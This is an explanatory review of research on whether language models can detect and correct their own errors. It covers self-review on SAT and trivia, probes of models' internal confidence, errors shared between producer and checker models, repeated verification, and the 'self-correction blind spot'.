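Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's ability to solve a problem and its ability to locate the error in someone else's attempt at it. This would be surprising if checking an answer were easier than finding one, as people often assume.

The assumption holds for problems whose answers can be checked quickly without solving the problem again. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used one such problem, SAT, which involves setting a list of variables to true or false so that every one of a set of conditions holds. There may be a vast number of combinations to search, but anyone can check a proposed answer by going through the conditions one at a time.

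Five models reviewed their own SAT answers without outside help, and all improved their scores. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On average, review removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Some of the repairs may have come from simply trying again, since the researchers didn't compare review with a second independent attempt. But models that couldn't recognise a right answer would have changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

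The same models gained much less on questions without such a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong SAT answers and changed none of its right ones to wrong ones. On very hard multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it first got 11% right, then corrected 12% of its wrong answers and changed 77% of its right ones to wrong ones. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the model had no good reason to keep them. On another test, made up of varied puzzles, review helped more with puzzles that two other models had rated as easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

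The steps in a worked solution usually can't be checked quickly. To check the line where a student adds two quantities, a model may have to work out whether the problem calls for adding them, which is part of solving it. In the experiments with students' solutions, locating an error was therefore a separate skill from solving the problem, and sometimes a harder one.

Stronger models often gain less from a separate review. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that self-correction methods improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but that for the models they classed as reasoning models, the methods added little and took a lot of time. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while working towards their first answer. If so, a small gain from later review doesn't mean a model is bad at finding errors.

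## Whether a model carries a separate signal that its answer is wrong

A system that always gives the answer it rates highest can't find a better one by checking the same ratings again. To find its own error, it needs information that its choice didn't already reflect. Fleming and Daw (2017) formalized this idea for people in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, and researchers at Google DeepMind have since applied it to language models.

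### One signal or two

Suppose someone has to say whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In Fleming and Daw's model, the true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person receives a noisy signal, X_act, with mean d and standard deviation σ_act. They answer "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Their confidence is the probability, given what they know, that their answer matches d.

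In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal as the answer. If σ_act is 1, the probability that the dots are moving right is 1 / (1 + e^(−2·X_act)). If the dots are moving left but noise pushes X_act up to 0.3, the person wrongly answers "right" with 65% confidence. Any signal that favoured "left" would have made them answer "left", so their confidence can't fall below 50%, and they can never judge their answer more likely wrong than right.

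A second-order system rates the answer with another signal, X_conf, which has its own noise, σ_conf. A typist's feel for a wrong keystroke might be such a signal. Fleming and Daw compare the calculation to judging another person's answer. Suppose both signals have independent noise of 1 and X_conf is −1.5. X_conf alone favours "left" by about 20 to 1. But the person knows that they answered "right" and that their answers are correct 84% of the time, which favours "right" by 5.3 to 1. Together, the odds are 3.8 to 1 for "left". Confidence in the answer drops to 21%, and the person realises they made an error.

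The share of their errors that a person notices depends on ρ, the correlation between the noise in the two signals. With the same noise levels, the person gets 84% of answers right whatever ρ is, but the equations imply that they notice 57% of their errors when ρ is 0, 34% when it is 0.5 and 13% when it is 0.9. When ρ is 1, the two signals are identical and the person notices none.

The model also predicts that people will judge their accuracy better after answering than before, because the answer provides information about the signal it was based on. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that support this prediction.

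A person can also notice an error without a separate signal. Fleming and Daw consider someone who keeps collecting evidence after answering, for example by watching the dots for another second, and who may find that the new evidence outweighs the old.

A first-order system can also have lower confidence in its answer when a question is open-ended. With two options, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%. A trivia question has thousands of possible answers, and the best may have a probability of only 20%. A first-order system could detect that this answer was probably wrong, though it still couldn't detect that another answer was better.

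### How Gemma judged its own answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked for a second signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing out any reasoning and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then saw each question again with its own answer and replied Y or N when asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, it saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and answered again. The software always picked the most probable token, so the second answer couldn't differ from the first by chance.

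Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Some of this gain may not come from noticing errors. The first answers were usually one to three tokens long, while the second often included reasoning, so Gemma may have done better partly because it wrote out its reasoning. Like the models in Li's experiment, it also often revised answers without having flagged an error. It changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved, and these made up 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed.

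Kumaran and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted which errors Gemma would flag. They scored each measure by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flagged answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen approved one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Among wrong answers, the probability Gemma had given to its answer's tokens scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while its stated confidence scored 0.70. This is good evidence against a purely first-order system, in which the signal that produced the answer should also explain the verdict. It doesn't settle whether Gemma has a separate signal or gathers more evidence when it reads the finished answer.

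Gemma's activations predicted its verdicts even better. Activations are the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer, and a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from them. Kumaran and colleagues applied a probe to the line break just after the answer, where *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) had found that models store the confidence they later state. Among wrong answers, the probe scored 0.96 at predicting Gemma's verdicts. A token's activations can't reflect any text that comes after it, so Gemma's verdict was largely determined before it reached the request to check.

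Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations hold more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. The probe's high score doesn't establish this, because they trained the probe to predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. A probe that predicts the verdicts almost perfectly will miss most of the errors that the verdicts miss.

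They also used activation patching to test whether Gemma uses the information at the line break. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so Gemma had no information about which answer it was judging. Its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, which recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring the token after it recovered nothing, even though a probe could read the verdict there too.

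So the line break carries information that Gemma can use to reach a verdict. That information may include the answer itself, however, since patching restores everything stored at the token, and later layers could then judge the answer afresh. Gemma also doesn't depend on the line break alone. When the researchers left the answer intact and averaged out only the line break, d′ hardly changed. Averaging out the answer's last token at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and averaging out both lowered it to 0.31.

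### Reluctance and missing information

Gemma flagged 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, the same rates as the reluctant checker in the earlier example. Kumaran and colleagues give its criterion as −1.34 because they count an approval as the positive response. If we count a flag as positive, as in that example, the criterion is +1.34, which indicates a strong reluctance to flag. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, Gemma would have flagged about 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones.

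Some bias against flagging answers as wrong is sensible, because about three-quarters of Gemma's answers were right. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a checker with Gemma's sensitivity would get the most verdicts right with a criterion of about 0.67, flagging 57% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. By this estimate, Gemma missed about a quarter of its errors because its criterion was too high. It would have missed another 43% of its errors even with the best criterion, because it lacked the information to tell them from right answers.

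Flagging more answers would not necessarily leave Gemma with more right ones. With a neutral criterion, it would flag about 118 more wrong answers and 136 more right ones per 1,000 questions. If it corrected a third of the extra wrong answers, it would gain 39 right ones, but that gain would disappear if it changed more than 29% of the extra right answers to wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma check wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were clearly wrong but on topic, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. It approved 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. Its criterion, which is higher when it is more reluctant to flag an answer as wrong, fell from 1.14 for its own answers to 0.14 for the unrelated ones. They describe this as a weakening of its bias towards approval.

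But Gemma never flagged more than 3% of right answers in any of these conditions, so there is little sign that it became more inclined to flag answers in general. The criterion is measured from the midpoint, which moves towards the cut-off when wrong answers become easier to recognise, so the criterion falls even if the cut-off stays where it is.

Gemma was much more likely to flag its answers as wrong in another task, in which it judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the "neither" cases, it flagged 66% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones. Its sensitivity was only 0.5, but it showed no bias against flagging, so such a bias isn't a fixed trait of the model.

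Telling a model how common errors are might also shift its cut-off. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them how common each kind was. Most models with post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, adjusted their answers more than this information justified. The raw versions adjusted theirs less. The models were judging other texts, so they might respond differently when checking their own answers.

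### Flagging errors and repairing them

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its new answer was right about 28% to 40% of the time, whether or not it had flagged the old one. It changed 97% of the errors it flagged, so it repaired roughly 30% of them. It flagged a similar share of its errors, 32%, so by the formula given earlier, perfect detection and perfect correction would raise its accuracy by similar amounts.

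The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was better at finding its errors than at fixing them. It flagged 50% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. It changed 85% of the wrong answers it flagged, but only 26% of those changes gave a right answer, so it corrected about 22% of the errors it flagged.

GPT-4o's wrong answers gave the opposite result. Gemma flagged 69% of the plausible ones, and when it changed any of GPT-4o's answers, it was right 83% to 89% of the time. It had answered most of these questions correctly itself, so it often only had to repeat its earlier answer. A model's own errors come disproportionately from questions it can't answer. Experimenters who insert wrong answers to questions a model can answer may therefore find a gap between finding and fixing errors that doesn't appear with the model's own errors.

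Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations could predict which of its revisions would succeed. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a predictor combining token probabilities, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict scored 0.475, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on the activations scored 0.614. The difference is statistically reliable but small, since the probe ranks a repairable error above an unrepairable one only 61% of the time. Qwen's probe did slightly better, at 0.68. Gemma's probe scored 0.86 in the sentence task, but Gemma had only two other labels to choose from in that task.

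### Probing models for knowledge of their own correctness

Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether an answer is right, instead of what verdict the model will give. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied models adding three-digit numbers. Their probes could read both the sum a model was going to give and the correct sum, even when the two differed. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value 74% of the time when a model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

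*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for longer solutions to maths problems. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the model's stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). After only the first step, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59.

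Such a probe may partly be detecting hard problems, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3B model, the probe's average error score was 0.28 for right solutions and 0.48 for wrong ones, so it was detecting something about the solution itself. For the 14B model, the averages were closer, at 0.45 and 0.50. Each comparison used only 18 problems.

If a model had information about its own errors that other models lack, its activations should predict those errors better than another model's activations do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) probed three models' activations as the models read a question, and found no such advantage overall. The models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions, which could have hidden a difference. On questions that one model got right and another got wrong, a model's own activations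 had an advantage of about 5% for facts, but none for maths. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B predicted which of Llama 3 70B's answers were right more accurately than Llama did.

A probe for correctness may also be picking up what the model believes. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions and judge their own answers, then compared right answers that the models rejected with wrong answers that they endorsed. A probe that tracks the truth should rate the rejected right answers higher. Lu trained probes to separate right from wrong answers in maths and tested them on questions about films, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probes rated the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu selected cases where belief and truth conflict, so the probes could still be accurate for most answers, where the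 two agree.

A model's activations may be least useful for detecting an error when the wrong answer comes from something the model has learned. For example, a model asked where a scientist was born might name the city where the scientist worked. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models produce such errors in much the same way as they recall facts. For a Llama model, methods based on internal states detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model need not represent that relation.

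Even when probes detect errors, they may add little to the information already in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to that information raised the AUROC by less than 0.005 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on another.

### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested for use by splitting a true-or-false probe for Gemma 2 9B into smaller patterns of activation and switching some off. Switching off patterns that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for patterns that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random patterns.

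Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to improve the models' answers, with little success. In one, Qwen2.5 3B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and they chose the one least likely to be wrong according to the probe's score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the twelve.

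In another test, the software prompted the model to try again only when its answer was wrong. Accuracy rose from 60% to 61%. Perfect detection therefore barely helped this model, which fixed only about one in forty of its errors.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that even a nearly perfect error detector may not predict whether a model will answer wrongly. They inserted wrong results into chains of arithmetic. Probes detected the altered chains with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model would recover from the error or give a wrong answer.

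Researchers have found internal signals that models use, but these don't always closely track whether an answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a probe reading Gemma 4's activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would later withhold that answer (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether the answer was right (0.66). Changing the activations changed how often the model withheld its answers.

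Researchers can more easily link a model's internal signal to whether its answer is correct when the answer is simple to check. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, so the model could check an attempt by comparing its result with the target. Switching off as few as three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers.

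Training can also change whether a model uses information it already has. Laubrock asked models whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered poorly before post-training and well afterwards. When the models judged whether an AI had written a text, their answers became less accurate on average after post-training, even though probes could still separate the two kinds of text well.

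## Errors that the producer and the checker share

A writer who thinks "enervating" means "energising" can approve the word every time they check it, because they rely on the same false belief that led them to choose it. Similarly, a language model that has wrongly learned that a scientist was born in Vienna will give Vienna as the birthplace and will probably accept that answer on review.

When a writer's mistake comes from a false belief, the text matches what the writer intended, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake. A model's wrong answer likewise agrees with whatever the model would check it against. Finding either error requires information from outside that belief, such as a dictionary or another person's view. The power plant operators Woods studied, for example, needed a newcomer to find their misdiagnoses.

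Checking is therefore most useful when it draws on something other than the knowledge used to produce the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking improved answers more for Sudoku, SAT and maths than for questions about science, society or everyday knowledge, where checking an answer usually requires already knowing it.

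### Shared beliefs and leniency

A checker that approves its own errors may be lenient, needing strong evidence of an error before it objects to its own work. If so, it should object more readily when it doesn't know who wrote the answer or when someone asks it to be strict.

A checker with a false belief has no evidence of the error it causes, because the wrong answer looks right. It will approve the same error in someone else's work. Asking it to be strict may only make it reject more right answers.

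One way to look for a model's false beliefs is to ask it the same question repeatedly. A false belief should produce the same wrong answer each time, while a slip should appear only in some of the answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia and science questions once in the usual way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

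When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers to the science questions, its AUROC was 0.76 for telling right answers from inconsistent errors, but only 0.63 for telling them from self-consistent errors. General leniency can't explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the model's cut-off for accepting an answer. The score of a probe trained on the model's activations also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79, so the activations seem to hold less information about self-consistent errors too.

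Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, their own checking may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

Researchers often test checkers by inserting errors into a text, so that they know where the errors are. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models recover from inserted errors far more often than from their own.

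The researchers had GPT-5 write the first few lines of a solution, ending in a wrong sum, and placed these lines at the start of a model's reasoning. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted lines gave the sum of three and four as six. The model continued from there and ended its reasoning with a total of $20. But when it wrote out its answer, it added three and four correctly and gave the right total, $18.

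The researchers tested one Qwen3 model and three models that DeepSeek derived from its reasoning model R1. On grade-school problems, the R1-derived models gave the right answer but left the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the reasoning in fewer than 6%.

The models rarely recovered when their own reasoning had gone wrong. Phan and colleagues report these natural recoveries as a share of all problems, at most 1.9%. The table instead gives them as a share of the cases where the model's reasoning was wrong, since a model can only recover in those cases.

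| Model | Recovered from inserted errors, grade-school maths | Recovered from natural errors, grade-school maths | Recovered from natural errors, harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 55% | 10.9% | 0% |
| R1 14B | 77% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| R1 32B | 74% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20% | 4.9% | 0% |

Qwen3's 20% recovery rate understates its ability, because it also openly corrected its reasoning in another 43% of cases. It recovered from about 35% of the inserted errors that it did not openly correct. Some of the figures for naturally occurring errors are based on very few cases. On the 500 harder problems, R1 32B's reasoning was wrong 13 times, and it recovered once.

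The gap would make sense if natural errors often came from false beliefs or missing knowledge. An inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is in a sum the model can already do, so the model can find it by redoing the sum. But many of the inserted errors were in problems that the models could solve, as was also the case when Gemma checked GPT-4o's wrong answers. A fairer test would compare natural and inserted errors in the same problems, using problems that the model sometimes solves. Theron chose problems this way but tested only natural errors.

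Tests with inserted errors can greatly overstate how well models catch the errors they actually make. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these natural errors even when the errors were presented as a user's, so authorship can't be the only reason models miss them.

It is also unclear whether the models noticed the inserted errors. Phan and colleagues call the recoveries hidden self-correction, but a model could also ignore its reasoning and solve the problem afresh. To test this, they withheld the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. However, the reasoning may repeat the numbers they needed, so they could have redone the sums without noticing the error. They are less likely to have relied on memorised answers, because they recovered in 69% to 72% of cases on problems rewritten with new names and numbers.

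### A direction that makes models more critical

Phan and colleagues then looked for the source of the recoveries in the models' activations. They used training problems that a model answered correctly both with and without an inserted error, and averaged its activations as it wrote each answer. They subtracted the average for runs without the error from the average for runs with it, and called the result the critique vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations pushes them towards those of a model that has recovered from an error.

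The direction seems related to objecting. The researchers found that it made words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" more likely in Qwen3, and words such as "Wait" and "however" more likely in R1 32B.

Models checking worked solutions found more errors with the direction added and fewer with it subtracted. On ProcessBench, adding it raised the share of errors they located by about five percentage points and their overall accuracy by about two, though Qwen3 also rejected a few more correct solutions. The effect was larger when the model had to recover from an inserted error. Adding the direction raised Qwen3's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

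Adding the direction helped much less on ordinary problems without inserted errors. Across four models and four sets of problems, it raised accuracy in seven of the 16 comparisons, made no difference in seven and lowered accuracy in two. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors in competition maths come from missing knowledge rather than failed checks. If so, making a model more critical wouldn't give it the knowledge needed to correct those errors.

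The direction may also partly reflect faulty reasoning, since only one of the two groups of runs contained faulty reasoning. A probe trained to tell the groups apart classified about two-thirds of the runs in which a model failed to recover as "recovered". The researchers treat this as close to chance, but a probe that responded only to recovery should have classified far fewer of them that way.

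### When every model checks every other

A checker may accept its own errors because it accepts almost anything, or because those errors are plausible to other checkers too. To rule out both explanations, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, its own and the other models', without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 judgements.

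The researchers analysed the judgements with a regression. In simplified form, for checker i and producer j:

log-odds of acceptance = aᵢ + bⱼ + d + sᵢ (only when i = j)

Here aᵢ is how readily the checker accepts wrong answers in general, bⱼ is how readily all checkers accept the producer's errors, and d adjusts for differences between datasets. Other terms adjust for question difficulty. With these accounted for, sᵢ is the checker's extra readiness to accept its own errors.

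All six models were more likely to accept an error if it was their own. The increase in the odds of acceptance was smallest for Lingshu (2.3 times as high) and largest for MedGemma (8.5 times as high). If the other factors in the analysis gave a checker a 50% chance of accepting an error, that chance would rise to 70% for Lingshu and 89% for MedGemma when the error was its own.

The models didn't know who had written each answer, so they can't have favoured their own work deliberately, but they may have found answers in their own style more convincing. To test for this preference, Jin and colleagues had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, models were 17.6 percentage points more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points. The researchers conclude that a general preference for one's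 own answers can't fully explain why the models were more likely to accept their own errors.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Models accept most right answers, which leaves less room for a preference to show. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentage points, no single model's preference for its own answers differed reliably between right and wrong answers. A model's preference for its own right answers may also not be leniency, because a model that uses the same belief to produce and check an answer will agree with itself whether the belief is true or false.

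Another test gives better evidence of shared errors, because the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier answers and so could not be lenient towards them. When the models retried questions after 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were right, and about 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Some of this repetition may be mechanical, since a model that always picks the most probable token tends to answer the same question the same way.

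Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first works out what visual detail would distinguish its answer from a rival one. It then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and decides which answer the observation supports. This lowered the share of wrong answers that models accepted from about 73% to 40%, but the averages imply that the share of right answers they accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6, so the models mainly became stricter.

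### Stronger producers and similar checkers

An error can also be hard to catch because it is well hidden. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers and found that better producers made errors that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. The comparison covered only problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, which makes it less likely that the stronger models' errors came from harder problems.

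Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Stronger models tended to make an early error and then reason consistently from it, which fits Li's suggestion that their errors are deeper. As a result, checking helped weaker producers more. On one set of maths problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed the larger Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

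Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, when a checker rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time. A checker that works this way will approve a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the producer.

Checkers also do worse when they resemble the producer. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them.

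The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. This fits Stav and colleagues' suggestion that such models already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in the strongest models' answers may therefore have already survived a check.

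However, strong models aren't always worst at checking their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of its own errors than of GPT-5's or Claude Sonnet 4's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been harder to catch.

### How much a different model helps

A second model might detect errors that a model can't detect in its own answers, if the two tend to make different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

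Other studies have found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models each picked a wrong option at random, they would agree a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially more often, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

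These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 9.6% is a share of all questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those Llama got right, while the 87% covers only models that failed. A second model helps mainly when it can answer the question correctly; otherwise, it may well make the same error.

Models also tend to err together when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

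### What repeated checks let through

A checker that misses an error by chance may catch it on a second look. Suppose each error has its own probability, α, of passing one check. It passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of errors that pass all k checks is the average of αᵏ over all errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the case where α varies between errors.

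Suppose 90% of errors each have a 20% chance of passing a check (α = 0.2), and the checker never catches the other 10% (α = 1). The average chance of an error passing one check is then 28%. If every error had that chance, the share passing k checks would be 0.28ᵏ.

| Number of checks | Errors that pass | Prediction if every error had α = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 7.8% |
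| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10.03% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.0003% |

The prediction fails because each check changes the mix of errors that remain. Of every 100 errors, 28 pass the first check, including 10 that the checker can never catch. After the second check, 13.6 remain, including those 10, so later checks face mostly errors that the checker can't catch.

Shared errors limit how reliable accepted answers can become. If the producer gets 80% of answers right and the checker always accepts right answers, about 97.6% of the answers that pass five checks are right, and further checks add almost nothing. Under the 0.28 prediction, 99.96% of the answers that pass five checks would be right.

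Repeated checks can do harm if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of rejecting a right answer. The share of accepted answers that are right then peaks at 96.5% after three checks and falls to 83% after 20. By then, the checker has rejected 88% of the right answers but none of the errors it can't detect.

Even when no error is certain to pass, repeated checks can catch fewer errors than expected. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers start out right, and the chance that an error passes a check, α, averages 0.3 but varies smoothly between 0 and 1 from error to error. After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 3,000 times as many as if every error had the average α.

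Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but results from real models are consistent with it. Park and colleagues' checker, described earlier, caught only 42% of omissions in five runs combined. Five independent runs that each caught only 20% would together have caught 67%. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end but accepted by the model, and the models corrected at most 6%.

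Researchers can estimate how much α varies by having a model check each error twice. In the example above, 13.6% of errors pass both checks, compared with the 7.8% that would pass if the checks were independent. The correlation between the two verdicts is the variance of α divided by ᾱ(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ is the average α, or about 0.29 here. But two checks can't show whether some errors always pass. After five checks in Han's simulations, errors that passed 97% of the time looked nearly the same as errors that always passed, but after 50 checks they no longer did.

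Researchers need to use the producer's natural errors for any of these estimates. If they inserted errors like 3 + 4 = 6 instead, they might find hardly any that pass every check, and conclude that a few more checks would catch nearly everything.

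## Whether it matters that the text is the model's own

A model that misses an error because of a false belief should miss it wherever it appears, but a model that is lenient towards its own work should catch it more often when the same words seem to come from someone else. Researchers have tested this by keeping the error the same and changing only where it appears in the conversation.

### The same error in two places

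A chatbot's model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from the model. Researchers can therefore insert words into the model's reply that it never produced. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents the same wrong answer in two ways. In one, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3", and the model can add to it or stop. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model leaves the error uncorrected in its own reply but corrects it when it is in the user's message.

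Tsui tested 14 open models that answered without a long chain of reasoning. The test used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school maths problems with solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 harder problems with errors that a language model had really made. A model succeeded if its final answer was right.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Error in its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
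|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is 0 if it makes no difference where the error appears and 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. The averages for grade-school maths give 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. Tsui's average over the 14 models is 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%, and four open models averaged 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems.

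Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors when a user seemed to have made them. But the two conditions also differ in whether the text seems to call for a response. A user who writes "The answer is 3" appears to want one, whereas a reply that already contains an answer looks finished. Tsui accepts that this design can't separate this difference from authorship, and claims that a text's role in the conversation has an effect, without claiming that authorship does.

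The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 2.0% when it was in the model's own reply. That is a blind spot of 89%, but moving the error to the user's message would yield only about 16 more right answers per 100 problems.

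### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the trivial questions, adding "Wait" worked slightly better than moving the error to the user's message. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

All three words force the model to continue and suggest that something is wrong. The word itself may therefore have prompted the models to look for an error they hadn't detected. Every answer in the test was wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. In Theron's experiment, described earlier, false warnings made a model much less accurate.

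Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Tsui counted phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none, and 95% contained at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Those examples are probably much longer, which would explain part of the difference.

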